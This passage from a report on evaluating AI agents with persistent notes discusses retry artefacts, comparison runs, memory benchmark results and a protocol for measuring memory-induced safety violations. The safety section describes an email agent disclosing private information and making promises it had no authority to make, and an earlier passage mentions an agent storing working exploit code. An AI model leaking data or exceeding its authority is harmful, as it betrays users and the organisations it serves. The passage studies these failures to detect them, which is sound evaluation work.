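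The advantage of knowing the format is easier to remove. Sommer and Arendasy report that merely familiarising people with the mechanics of a test has a negligible effect on their scores. The effect could be much larger for agents, since an agent that saves a correct answer under the wrong file name may score zero. The evaluator should give every copy of the agent, with or without notes, the same full description of the answer format and the same few sample questions.

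### The Solomon four-group design

A first test can also change how much people learn from later teaching. For example, pupils who have just failed five questions about fractions may listen more carefully to a lesson on fractions. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a way to measure this with four groups. The first group takes a first test and is then taught, the second only takes the first test, the third is only taught, and the fourth does neither. All four then take the final test.

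For agents, earlier work takes the place of teaching. The evaluator starts all the copies without notes. Some of them take a first form of the test and keep any notes they write during it, and some do twenty sessions of ordinary work. The final test is a parallel form of the first. The scores here are invented:

| Earlier test | Earlier work | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% |
| Yes | No | 46% |
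| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | Yes | 65% |

The earlier test alone added 6 points and the work alone added 12. Together they added 25, 7 more than their sum. Perhaps the agent learned from the test which facts were worth writing down, and so took better notes at work. Suppose an evaluator ran only the copies that had both, and they scored 40% on the first test and 65% on the last. All 25 points would seem to come from the work, although an agent that had never seen the test would have gained only 12.

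The extra 7 points are calculated from four means, so they are as hard to measure as a difference between two agents' gains. If the standard error is 6 points, the evaluator would need almost three times as many runs for a 7-point result to be significant at the 5% level.

Psychologists need this design because they can't undo the effect of taking a test on a person. An evaluator of agents can often avoid the problem by testing a copy of the agent, then deleting the copy and everything it wrote. The original agent never takes the test, so two groups are enough. Four groups are worth the extra work if the agent will take the test as part of its normal use, as when a company runs the same acceptance test every month on an agent that keeps its notes.

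### Retries that look like learning

An agent that solves a task 30% of the time has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing five independent tries in a row. If the evaluator scores only its best try, the agent succeeds about 83% of the time without having learned anything.

| Number of tries | Success on the latest try | At least one success so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 51% |
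| 3 | 30% | 66% |
| 5 | 30% | 83% |
| 10 | 30% | 97% |

The last column looks like a learning curve when plotted. The same thing happens with graded scores. If an agent's scores on a task are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of six independent tries will average almost 63.

A test can include retries without anyone intending it. *Continual Learning Exam*, for instance, lets the agent revise failed work once, and the median configuration passed the first level of 62.5% of its ladders. An agent that ignored the feedback but had a 39% chance of passing on each of two independent tries would do about as well. The benchmark's agents may well have used their feedback, but the pass rate alone isn't enough to establish that they did.

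The 83% is the most that five independent tries can produce from an average success rate of 30%, and they reach it only if every task is equally hard. If the agent solves half of the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the others, its average is still 30%, but five tries solve only 49% of tasks. An evaluator should therefore measure the effect of retries by running the agent several times without notes, rather than calculate it from an average.

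The simplest way to avoid the problem is to score one try per task and use new tasks for the final test. But sometimes the success rate over several tries is what matters. A programmer whose tests reliably catch bad code can let the agent try five times and keep the version that passes. Someone attacking a computer system may get five tries before anybody notices. In these cases, the evaluator should give copies of the agent with and without notes five tries each, so that the difference between their success rates still measures the value of the notes.

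### EdgeBench's control for retries

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's research group Seed, includes a direct test of this explanation. Its 134 tasks range from scientific data analysis to machine-checked proofs, and an agent can work on each for at least 12 hours. The agent can submit its work to a hidden judge many times and gets feedback, such as scores or diagnoses of faults. Its result at any moment is its best score so far. Averaged over all tasks, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 39.0 points after two hours to 51.3 after twelve.

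The average curves of the five models tested closely fit the formula

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where S_max is the highest score the agent approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that, and β sets how steep the rise is. *EdgeBench* explains this shape as the result of solved parts of a task helping to unlock further parts.

However, retries alone can produce the same shape. Imagine an agent that never learns and has a constant chance λ per hour of solving a given task. After t hours it has solved that task with probability 1 − e^(−λt). If λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean m, the average share of tasks solved is

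1 − 1 / (1 + mt) = 1 / (1 + (1/m) / t),

which is the benchmark's formula with S_max = 1, t_mid = 1/m and β = 1. If λ varies more widely between tasks than this, the curve is usually flatter, like one with β below 1. If λ varies less, or is the same for every task, the curve is steeper, like one with β above 1. A good fit to the formula is therefore no evidence of learning by itself, and neither is a β above 1. *EdgeBench* itself warns that with enough independent tries "the best of them climbs by luck alone".

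To test for learning, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its workspace, files and all feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts. The researchers discarded everything between attempts and counted only the best result. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1.

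Both conditions had the same total time and took the best score, so retries cannot explain the 6.9-point difference. Chance might explain some of it, since there were only 17 tasks. If the difference varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 12 points (an invented figure), the 95% interval would run from about 1 to 13 points.

The comparison also doesn't show that learning accounts for all of the 6.9-point difference. An agent that works continuously on a large program for ten hours can keep building on its code, while a restarted agent has to write the program again. The continuous agent would be ahead even if it had learned nothing. *EdgeBench* recorded an average of 57.2 hours of expert effort per task across the whole benchmark, so two hours may be too short for some of the work.

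It is unclear how much persistent notes contributed to the result, because the agent worked on one task in a single continuous run. It could rely on the conversation in its context, which an agent loses when a session ends. In a separate comparison on 42 tasks, the same model did better with a context window of 1 million tokens than with one of 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. Both versions could save files, but the files evidently did not make up for the smaller context. Some of what helped in the 12-hour runs might therefore be lost if the agent had to pass everything on through notes.

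Two more conditions would show how much of the advantage comes from the notes. In both, the agent would work in six two-hour sessions. In one, it would keep only its notes and start each session with the original files. In the other, it would keep its half-finished work but lose its notes and the conversation. If the version with notes scored 41, notes alone would preserve about 70% of the advantage. That result would cover only one task, so the evaluator would need to add a different task at the end to find out whether the notes help with anything else.

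### Counting new best scores

Checking for the effect of retries takes less work with a log of submissions. If the tries are independent and their scores come from the same distribution, the nth try has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far, whatever that distribution is (ignoring ties). The expected number of new bests in n tries is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 6 for 224 tries.

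*EdgeBench* describes a run of 224 submissions in which an agent using GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves from the raw signal. At least 27 of the submissions raised the best score by 0.1 points or more, which would almost never happen with independent retries. The judge's feedback showed that the weakest part of the analysis was the speed and separation of the two objects that produced the waves. The agent concentrated on that part and raised its score from 64.2 to 89.0 with 17 submissions in about an hour.

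The count does not rule out blind trial and error. An agent that makes random changes to its best version and keeps whatever scores higher will also set many new bests, without knowing why a change worked. Reading the log can help, since an agent that goes straight to the weakest part of its work is doing more than guessing. Some of the improvement may also be specific to this judge, because the same judge gave the feedback and the final score. The researchers chose this run as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

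The same reasoning applies to *EdgeBench*'s best-known claim, that the speed at which agents learn doubles about every three months. *EdgeBench* measured how far each model's best score rose in two hours on 18 tasks where models started with similar scores. This gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The paper doesn't attribute the trend to more frequent submissions, because a larger share of newer models' submissions also set new bests. That larger share is better evidence than the rise in scores alone, but it still doesn't separate understanding from well-organised trial and error. A newer model may also have more knowledge from training that becomes useful only after the first attempt.

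### Six comparison runs

Once the evaluator has controlled for retries, the content of the notes still needs explaining. Suppose an agent has finished twenty sessions of work and the evaluator has a memory snapshot from the end. Six sets of copies then attempt the same 100 new tasks, once each. They differ only in the notes they start with. (The scores are invented.)

| Notes at the start | Score | Explanation the run can exclude |
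|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | The tasks were easy enough without notes |
| The agent's own | 58% | The agent can use notes but doesn't write useful ones |
| Irrelevant notes of the same length | 38% | Any extra text would have helped |
| Another agent's, from the same work | 55% | Only the agent that wrote the notes can benefit from them |
| An expert's | 80% | There was nothing useful to write down, or the agent can't use notes |
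| The agent's own, with answers removed | 52% | The agent only copied stored answers |

The gain between the first two runs is 18 points. Irrelevant notes lower the score slightly, so the gain doesn't come from having more text in the context. Notes the same agent wrote about a different database or codebase work well as irrelevant notes because they have the right style and length. The evaluator shouldn't use the run with irrelevant notes as the baseline, because irrelevant text can distract an agent. Measuring from that run's 38% would add 2 points to the gain just because the agent's own notes aren't distracting.

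Another agent's notes help an agent nearly as much as its own, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from information about the workplace that anyone could use. The evaluator can have two agents exchange notes to find out whether an agent is good at writing notes or at using them. Suppose a second agent scores 62% with its own notes and 66% with the first agent's. Both agents then do slightly better with the first agent's notes, so those notes are probably better. The second agent scores higher than the first with either set, but it may simply be stronger, so the evaluator also needs to test it without notes.

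The agent scored 22 points higher with the expert's notes than with its own. The expert's notes contained information that the agent could have used but either did not write down or did not keep. Testing with expert notes matters most when an agent's own notes have no effect, because it shows whether there was anything useful to write down.

Removing the answers from the notes lowers the score by 6 points, a third of the gain. The evaluator has to remove final results, finished code and the exact queries that produced them, and leave facts about the environment and advice about method. A program can find answers that appear word for word, but a person or another model has to find paraphrases such as "just over four thousand". It helps to replace the deleted text with neutral text of the same length, so that the two sets of notes differ only in whether they contain the answers.

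This editing can remove too much. The note "Prices are in cents, since the stapler came out at 1,299" contains both a fact and an answer, and the agent may trust the fact less if the stapler's price is removed. The evaluator can instead leave the notes alone and change the questions so that every stored answer is wrong. If the notes give the number of purchases in March and the question asks about August, an agent that copies will report the March figure, so the evaluator can count copied answers directly.

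Small differences between these runs may be due to chance. If each score has a standard error of 3 points, the 6-point difference attributed to stored answers could easily be chance. The evaluator should also repeat the runs that use the agent's own notes, with snapshots of those notes from several histories.

Every set of copies should have the same limits on time and tokens. An agent with notes sometimes works longer because its notes include reminders to check its answers. If the copies without notes stopped early because of a lower limit, some of the gain comes from the extra work. The evaluator can check this by giving the copies without notes a higher limit that includes the tokens the other agent spent writing and reading its notes.

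The six runs together cost less than six times as much as one, because three of them skip the twenty sessions of work, which are usually the expensive part. An evaluator who can't afford all six should choose runs that address the most likely objection. If the gain is surprisingly large, that objection is usually that the agent copied answers. If the gain is near zero, the run with an expert's notes is more informative.

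### When a stored answer counts

Remembering an answer is sometimes part of the ability that a test measures. *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* gives the example of a test of learning word pairs, which is meant to measure how well people remember particular answers. But on a test that asks people to manipulate an object, a remembered answer is not evidence of their skill.

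Whether a stored answer should count depends on the agent's job. Suppose customers ask a help-desk agent thirty times a week how to return a damaged parcel. If the agent worked out the answer on Monday and saved it, its quick reply on Tuesday is a real ability that the company is paying for. If the answer came from an official solution provided after each test task, the deployed agent may never get such an answer, and counting it would overstate what the agent can do. A stored answer should count if the agent could have obtained it the same way at work and the same question will come up there again while the answer is still correct.

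Repeated questions may be much more common in the test than at work, so the evaluator should report scores on them separately. Suppose an agent scores 95% on questions it has answered before and 52% on new ones. In a test where half the questions are repeats, it scores 73.5%. If only 10% of the questions at work are repeats, it would score 56.3%. A company can use the two separate scores to calculate the result for its own share of repeats.

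Answers can also leak from one evaluation into the next. People who take a test sometimes memorise the questions and share them. According to Sommer and Arendasy, reusing these questions makes them easier and less able to separate strong candidates from weak ones, and the test may come to measure long-term memory instead of the intended skill. Agents can leak questions more efficiently because one agent can save a whole test word for word and others can load the file. Before reusing a test, an evaluator should search the agent's notes for text from the questions and delete any notes the agent wrote during an earlier evaluation.

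Evaluators should treat stored answers differently when they test a dangerous ability. Suppose an agent needs five tries to find a working attack on a common piece of software, and then saves the code. Its later successes involve no new reasoning, and a test with the answers removed would show little skill. But the saved code works on every computer with the same flaw, and anyone who obtains the notes can use it. The evaluator should test the agent with its saved answers to estimate the harm it could do, and without them to estimate whether it could find the next flaw.

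## What comparisons with and without notes have found

Several research groups have run the same agents on the same tasks with and without their earlier experience. The experience usually improved results when researchers had designed the tasks so that early work would help with later work. On more ordinary tasks, or when agents had to decide for themselves what to write down, it often made little or no difference and sometimes made results worse. Agents in some studies kept only notes, while agents in others kept a whole conversation.

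### Twelve systems on six sequences

The broadest comparison is *Continual Learning Bench*, which tested 12 combinations of a model and a way of keeping experience. The table shows each combination's average normalised gain across the benchmark's six sequences, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Whole conversation | Notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | Claude Code 23.9% ± 5.7 |
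| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | Mem0 20.2% ± 5.9, Codex 14.6%, ACE 8.6% ± 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | 9.4% ± 3.0 | not tested |

The notepad is text that the model revises at every step and reads at the next. ACE keeps a list of lessons and updates it after each task. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep one conversation going and summarise it when it gets long.

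Every system gained on average, and the best achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. The intervals don't account for chance error in the single stateless run, but luck is unlikely to explain gains of 15% to 25%.

Keeping the whole conversation beat the notepad by 7 points with Sonnet 4.6 (95% interval about ±5) and by 12 points with GPT-5.4 (about ±10), so both differences are probably real. With Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad was 3 points ahead, which could be chance. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as keeping the whole conversation. Keeping the whole conversation therefore usually did better than a dedicated memory system, but not always. A full run with GPT-5.4 cost $18.40 this way, compared with $62.80 for ACE, the most elaborate memory system.

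This advantage may not last in long deployments. The longest sequence has 120 tasks, but an agent that has worked for months can't fit its whole history into the context window. For such an agent, the results for the notepad, Mem0 and ACE are more relevant, with gains of 8% to 20%.

The averages also hide large differences between sequences. Sonnet 4.6 with the whole conversation, the best system overall, gained very little on the coding, poker and survival sequences, so its gains on the other three must have averaged about 50%. In sales forecasting, its score rose by the third task and stayed up. In the radio sequence, it improved steadily as it mapped the transmitters. On the database questions, experience mainly prevented complete failures, since the stateless version often scored zero. An evaluator who tested this system only on coding would have concluded that a memoryless test was accurate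 enough, but would have concluded the opposite from sales forecasting alone.

### Keeping old knowledge and absorbing new

*Continual Learning Bench* divides each gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first task after conditions change, when the agent can use only its earlier experience. Plasticity is the gain on the tasks that follow, as the agent gets feedback about the new conditions. In the poker sequence, an agent shows stability if it plays well in the first hand after an earlier opponent returns, and plasticity if it improves over the next few hands.

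Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the most stable gains but was slower to take in new information. Claude Code and the systems that kept the whole conversation adapted faster. ACE and GPT-5.4 with the whole conversation showed almost no stability, so they improved while conditions stayed the same and lost most of the benefit at each change. A company whose software changes every month might get less from such a system than the system's average gain suggests.

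There is much less data on stability than on plasticity. The database sequence has only one migration, so each run has only one question directly after a change, and the five runs give five such answers in total.

### Notes kept by older and newer Claude models

Anthropic's November 2026 study of agent memory used the benchmark's database questions but tested notes more strictly. According to 机器之心, Claude answered each question in a new session and carried over only a folder of notes. After answering, it learned the correct answer and could write notes for later.

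박정환's (2026) Korean summary of the study, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, gives average scores for three recent models. The last two columns are calculated from these scores.

| Model | Without notes | With notes | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 | about 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 0.53 |
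| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 0.53 |

All three gained a lot, so a memoryless test would have underestimated each of them on this work. It's harder to say whether Opus 5 really gained more than the other two. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.4 (an invented figure), the difference between two gains, with one run of 40 questions each, has a standard error of about 0.13. Reducing that to 0.04, half the difference between the gains of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, would take about ten runs of each kind.

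The older models kept worse notes. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files containing unchecked guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had confirmed. Opus 5 was the first to write complete notes consistently. Most of its entries included a rule, how it knew the rule was right, and warnings about mistakes it had made.

Sonnet 4.6 read its notes less than half the time before answering, whereas Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes folder first and to test its guesses, its score nearly doubled. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 only had to be told that the folder existed. More specific rules could do harm, since both models lost most of the benefit of having notes when told to record only failures.

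Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain in *Continual Learning Bench* when it could see the whole conversation, so it was evidently able to use earlier experience. It did much worse when it had to decide what to save and remember to read its notes. A stateful test of Sonnet 4.6 could therefore give a high or a low result depending on one sentence in the harness's instructions.

### The Pokémon experiment

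The same study included the experiment in which an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7 (released in early 2025), kept 413 memory files and a newer one, Claude Fable 5, kept ten. Both models played *Pokémon Red*. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had earned one badge, the game's measure of progress, and Fable 5 had earned four.

机器之心 explains how the larger collection of files hindered Sonnet 3.7. The model made a file for every battle, item and character it met. The files went out of date as the game changed, and maintaining them took more and more of the model's effort. At about step 10,000, it began a fourth "main" folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and did not move in the game.

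After failing seven times to catch a very easy Pokémon, Fable 5 found that changing the timing of its button presses worked, and its notes included this as a rule. Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes and finished the game.

Neither model played without a notes folder, so the experiment can't show how much either gained from its notes. Running each model once without the folder would provide baselines.

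### Whether memoryless tests understate stronger models more

These results only partly support the conclusion that tests without notes understate the abilities of stronger models more than those of weaker ones.

Newer Claude models wrote better notes, read them more reliably, and needed less instruction to benefit. But a stronger model also has less room to improve. Notes narrowed Opus 5.5's lead over Opus 5 from 0.09 points to about 0.02. The normalised gain, which adjusts for the room left to improve, was also no larger for Opus 5.5. A rough calculation on the scale of Embretson's model, treating the scores as success rates, gives a change of about 1.3 for Opus 5 and 1.0 for both newer models.

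*Continual Learning Bench* also provides evidence against a simple trend. When the models kept the whole conversation, Sonnet 4.6's normalised gain was 5.9 points higher than Opus 4.7's, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 10.2 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Each difference has an interval of about ±5.5 points. In both pairs, the newer model gained less and was more expensive to run.

Stronger models seem better at managing their own notes, but notes can still raise their scores by less than they raise weaker models' scores. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the next model will gain at least as much from notes as last year's model did. The pattern might reverse on harder work, where even the newest models have a lot left to learn.

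### Puzzles that come back

Most of these gains come from tests in which the agent receives the right answer or detailed feedback. Lenton and colleagues gave agents much less information. In *Continual-ARC*, the agent has to infer the rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another. Each of the 25 puzzles appears eight times with a new grid, for a total of 200 attempts. Before answering, the agent can request up to eight worked examples, each of which uses 1 unit of a 16-unit budget. A wrong answer also uses 1 unit, and the agent learns only that it was wrong. If the agent fails after eight wrong answers, the attempt counts as using the full budget.

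An agent that remembers a rule needs no examples the next time, so its spending shows how much it has learned:

share learned = (spending without notes − spending with notes) / (spending without notes − spending with perfect memory)

Even an agent with perfect memory has to use some of its budget the first time it sees a puzzle. Suppose an agent uses 40% of its budget on average without notes and 25% with them, and would use 10% with perfect memory. Notes then save 15 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the share learned is 0.5. Dividing by 30 is fairer than dividing by the full 40, because no memory could have helped with a puzzle the agent had not seen before.

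After the 200 attempts, the researchers froze each agent and tested it on 100 new grids from the same 25 puzzles. The table shows the share of its spending that each agent saved by keeping its notes, with 95% intervals for the two smaller models. GPT-6 Luna ran in three harnesses, so its column gives the range across them.

| What the agent was told about notes | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash | GPT-6 Luna |
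|---|---|---|---|
| Only the harness's usual instructions | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.03) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.33) | no measurable saving |
| To save anything that might help | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.07) | 0.26 (0.13 to 0.39) | 0.07 to 0.42 |
| To save one checked program per puzzle | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.13) | 0.74 (0.64 to 0.84) | 0.62 to 0.72 |

With the usual instructions, only GLM-5.3 Flash saved anything measurable, although every agent knew that the puzzles would return with new grids. A very simple program that stored the examples and showed them again saved 0.37 with Qwen3.5-9B and 0.44 with GLM-5.3 Flash, more than either model's own notes. (Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported a similar lack of progress in July 2026 on its EBR-bench, where models did not improve over repeated games.)

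In the blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), the results changed when the researchers told the agents to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the examples and keep it for next time. During the 200 attempts, GPT-6 Luna then saved 17% to 62% of what perfect memory could have saved, depending on which of three harnesses it used. The comparison runs had the same instructions but lost their notes, so the instructions alone can't explain the savings.

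The advice came from people who knew that every puzzle's rule could be written as a short program. A company's staff may not know which kind of note suits their work, and the agents did not work it out themselves. The first row of the table is therefore the best forecast for a company that installs a harness and keeps its default settings. The last row is better suited to an evaluator who wants to know the most an agent can do. The advice alone was not enough for Qwen3.5-9B, which saved 0.34 only when GLM-5.3 Flash wrote its notes and both models had the advice.

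None of these notes helped when Lenton and colleagues gave the agents 100 new puzzles made from the same building blocks as the first 25. The best-guided agent, GLM-5.3 Flash, saved 0.07, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16. Training the weights of Qwen3.5-9B on GLM's moves saved 0.29 on the same test. On this evidence, notes made agents better at particular jobs but not at puzzles in general. Most of the runs used fairly small models, so stronger ones may be able to write notes that carry over further.

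### Failures in writing and finding notes

Two agents can both gain nothing from keeping notes for different reasons, and they then need different remedies. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of an agent's notes separately from how well the agent used them. Five models traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 American shares with imaginary money for 30 days, making decisions every four hours. Each model ran once with a store of notes and once without. A language model graded both the quality of the notes and their use on a scale from 0 to 1.

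| Model | Searches | Notes stored | Quality of notes | Quality of use | Change in return (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 332 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.76 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 712 | 41 | 0.94 | 0.68 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 319 | 93 | 0.94 | 0.50 | −1.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 291 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.86 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 415 | 11 | 0.88 | 0.74 | −6.5 |

The returns provide almost no evidence about whether notes help. They fell by an average of 0.9 points, with a 95% interval across the five models of about −5.5 to +3.7. Luck also has a large effect on market returns over a single month.

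GPT-5.4 searched its notes 332 times but stored only one, a general rule that it kept finding again, so its problem was writing notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest store and well-written notes but made the worst use of them. Grok 4.20 wrote less impressive notes and used them best. An evaluator who counted note files or graded their quality would have wrongly ranked Gemini above Grok.

*Continual-ARC* also has clear examples of failures in note-writing. In the prime-agent harness, a note survived the session only if the agent marked it as global, which GPT-6 Luna never did. Another harness, hermes-agent, loaded its notes almost every one of the 175 times a puzzle came back, but the notes contained only general advice, which made no difference to spending.

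With GLM-5.3 Flash, the prime-agent harness had the opposite problem, showing the model the right rule on only 26% of returns. Evaluators can easily mistake this for a failure of the model, and they can find it only by checking what text reached the context.

### Notes that agents see but do not use

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether agents act on what they remember, using tasks from customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In a typical sequence, a customer agrees on a refund amount in one session, and the agent must pay it in a later one. A program checked that the amount did not appear in the later session.

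Without memory, gpt-4.1-mini solved none of these tasks. With various kinds of memory, it solved 55% to 100% of those that needed a single earlier fact. This is the clearest case of a test without memory understating an agent's ability, but the researchers designed the tasks to be impossible without the earlier fact. On tasks that needed no earlier fact, the same agent succeeded 83% to 100% of the time without memory.

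The harder tasks involved facts that had changed, such as a refund that the customer had renegotiated. One kind of memory searched for records with a similar meaning and often returned the old and new values together, with nothing to show which was later. In 55 cases the text the agent received included the current value, but the agent ignored it in 25 of them (45%). In an earlier version of the experiment with a simpler search, it ignored the current value in 53% of such cases.

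With 55 cases, the 95% interval around the 45% is about 32% to 59%, even if the cases are independent. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the program that checked whether the agent used a value sometimes missed values written in a different format. The result is specific to one small model and one kind of search. Across three models, agents with a memory that rewrote its summary after every session, keeping only the latest value, solved 80% to 100% of the tasks with changed facts. Agents with the search solved 30% to 95%.

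An agent may also have good reasons not to act on a note. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded only 75% of the time when given the full history of a refund, whereas three weaker models always succeeded. When it failed, it quoted the right amount but pointed out that the only evidence for that amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said, and it asked for a supervisor, which a bank might well prefer. Mishra and Mishra could distinguish this from a memory failure because they included a run in which the agent saw the full history.

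A note helps only if the agent sees it and acts on it, so the success rates of the two steps multiply. If GLM-5.3 Flash saw the right rule on 26% of returns and acted on 55% of the rules it saw, as gpt-4.1-mini did with changed facts, only 14% of returns would benefit. This is an illustration, because the two figures come from different models and tasks. If each note the agent used raised its chance of success by 50 percentage points, the overall gain would be about 7 points. Showing it the right note every time would raise the gain to 27.5 points, without changing the model or what it writes.

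### Notes that make an agent worse

Froger and colleagues chained together ordinary phone and coding tasks, and DeepSeek v4 Pro did 5.9 percentage points worse on them with memory than without it. The agents kept their conversations as well as their files, so part of the loss may come from a crowded context rather than bad notes. Still, the result suggests that carrying experience forward doesn't automatically help with everyday work and may make some agents less reliable.

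Notes can do more harm when the facts they record change. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, describes a test in which agents that only ever added to their notes scored 0.21 once the facts had reversed, while agents with no memory scored 0.31. Mishra and Mishra could not have seen such a loss, because their agents already scored zero without memory.

One part of the *Pokémon* experiment shows that a single wrong note can stop an agent's progress. Claude had to cross a mountain from west to east, and it used a building near the western entrance as a landmark. It then wrote that the building was on the eastern side. With that note, it believed it had already crossed, and it fell down the same one-way slope three times. It never reached the next city in that run. Anthropic then let Claude check a copy of the notes against the record of past sessions.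 Claude found and corrected the mistake, and with the corrected notes it crossed the mountain. This is only one pair of runs, but the notes were the only intended difference between them.

Even accurate notes may distract an agent. *Told what to keep, they keep it* reports that at GPT-6 Luna's lowest effort setting, hermes-agent ran code an average of 2.7 times per puzzle when it kept its notes and 15.4 times when it did not. The agent may have read general advice instead of working on the problem.

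The same post reports that the agent solved 52% of puzzles when a note naming the puzzle was retrieved, and 81% when none was. This comparison is weaker because the agent may have written more about the puzzles it found hard. Comparing its results on the same puzzles with and without those notes would show whether the notes lowered its success rate.

### When a memoryless score is too low, about right or too high

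A simple model helps to explain why these results differ so much. Suppose that on a share r of tasks, a note reaches the agent and it does what the note says. The agent succeeds if the note is right and fails if it is wrong. If a is the share of these notes that are right, p is the agent's success rate on the same tasks without notes, and c is the average loss from reading notes that don't apply, then

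gain = r × (a − p) − c.

In this model, notes help only if they are right more often than the agent is when it starts from scratch. Suppose the agent follows a note on 30% of tasks, 90% of those notes are right, and irrelevant notes lower its score by 1 point on average.

| Success without notes (p) | Gain from notes | Memoryless score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.3 × 50 − 1 = +14 points | Too low |
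| 85% | 0.3 × 5 − 1 = +0.5 points | About right |
| 95% | 0.3 × (−5) − 1 = −2.5 points | Too high |

Real agents don't follow notes blindly, and a strong agent may notice that a note is wrong, so the model overestimates the harm. It also leaves out time savings. But it fits the pattern of the experiments fairly well.

A memoryless test understates an agent most when the work depends on facts that the agent can't know or easily find out, when earlier tasks reveal those facts, and when the right note reaches the agent. All three conditions held for the database questions and the refunds. They held for the returning puzzles only after somebody told the agents what to save. If the harness is poor at choosing notes, r is close to zero and the memoryless score is about right, even for an agent that could have learned a lot.

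An agent's score without notes is also roughly accurate when the agent can look the information up. Anthropic had Claude build a set of linked notes about a software company's 350,000 files, then asked it 25 questions about them. Claude met 53% of the grading criteria with only a search tool and 61% when it also had the notes. On 24 questions about mergers, many of which needed facts from several documents, the notes raised the score from 73% to 87%. In another legal task, where a single file usually contained the answer, the notes made no clear difference. These tests are small, but they suggest that notes help most when the information is scattered across documents.

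Testing an agent without its notes overstates how well it performs with them when the notes are outdated or wrong, especially if the agent would usually succeed on its own. This can happen when a company upgrades the model but keeps the old model's notes. If the old model succeeded 40% of the time without notes, following notes that were 70% accurate was a clear improvement. A new model that succeeds 85% of the time without notes will do worse if it follows the same ones.

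## Testing whether safety changes as notes accumulate

Notes can change an agent's safety as well as its performance. An agent with months of notes might reveal to one customer something it learned from another, or agree to a request it would have refused on its first day. Most safety tests would miss these changes. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that developers test a system just before release and assume it won't change afterwards.

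One alternative is to count an agent's violations each month as it works. The count will probably rise, but the notes may not be the cause.

### Why a rising count proves little

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an email agent 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, an American energy company, dating from January 2000 to August 2001. They counted unsafe replies, such as those that disclosed private information or made promises the agent had no authority to make. The total rose for an agent with memory, but it also rose for one without memory, which earlier emails could not have affected. Enron was approaching collapse during those months, so more email arrived and more of it was sensitive.

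A running total of violations can never fall, and it rises even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Dividing by the number of emails corrects for volume but not for changes in content. Suppose an agent mishandles 10% of sensitive emails and 1% of the others. If the share of sensitive emails grows from 10% to 40%, its violation rate rises from 1.9% to 4.6%, although it handles each kind of email as before.

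A better test compares agents with and without memory on the same emails. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found more violations among the agents with memory. But even if the gap widened over time, the growing notes might not be the cause, because later emails may offer more opportunities to leak something. To isolate the effect of accumulation, the evaluator has to ask the same questions as the notes grow.

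### The same probes at every exposure

The researchers' protocol does this with memory snapshots and probes, which are fixed test requests that never enter the agent's notes. It has five steps:

1. Replay the first part of a history, such as the first 200 interactions, and let the agent store what it normally would.
2. Freeze the notes.
3. Give the agent the probes without letting it save anything about them.
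4. Give the same model the same probes with the same settings but no notes.
5. Reset the agent and repeat with a longer part of the history.

For the office agents, the researchers took a snapshot every 200 interactions and used 40 probes each time. A violation counts as memory-induced only if the reply with notes is unsafe, the reply without notes is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved from memory. The rate after ℓ interactions is

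q(ℓ) = probes with a memory-induced violation / all probes.

In this invented example, the researchers trace all 12 violations in the first row to the notes:

| Reply with notes | Reply without notes | Probes | Counts towards q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Safe | 12 | Yes |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 3 | No |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | No |
| Safe | Safe | 20 | No |

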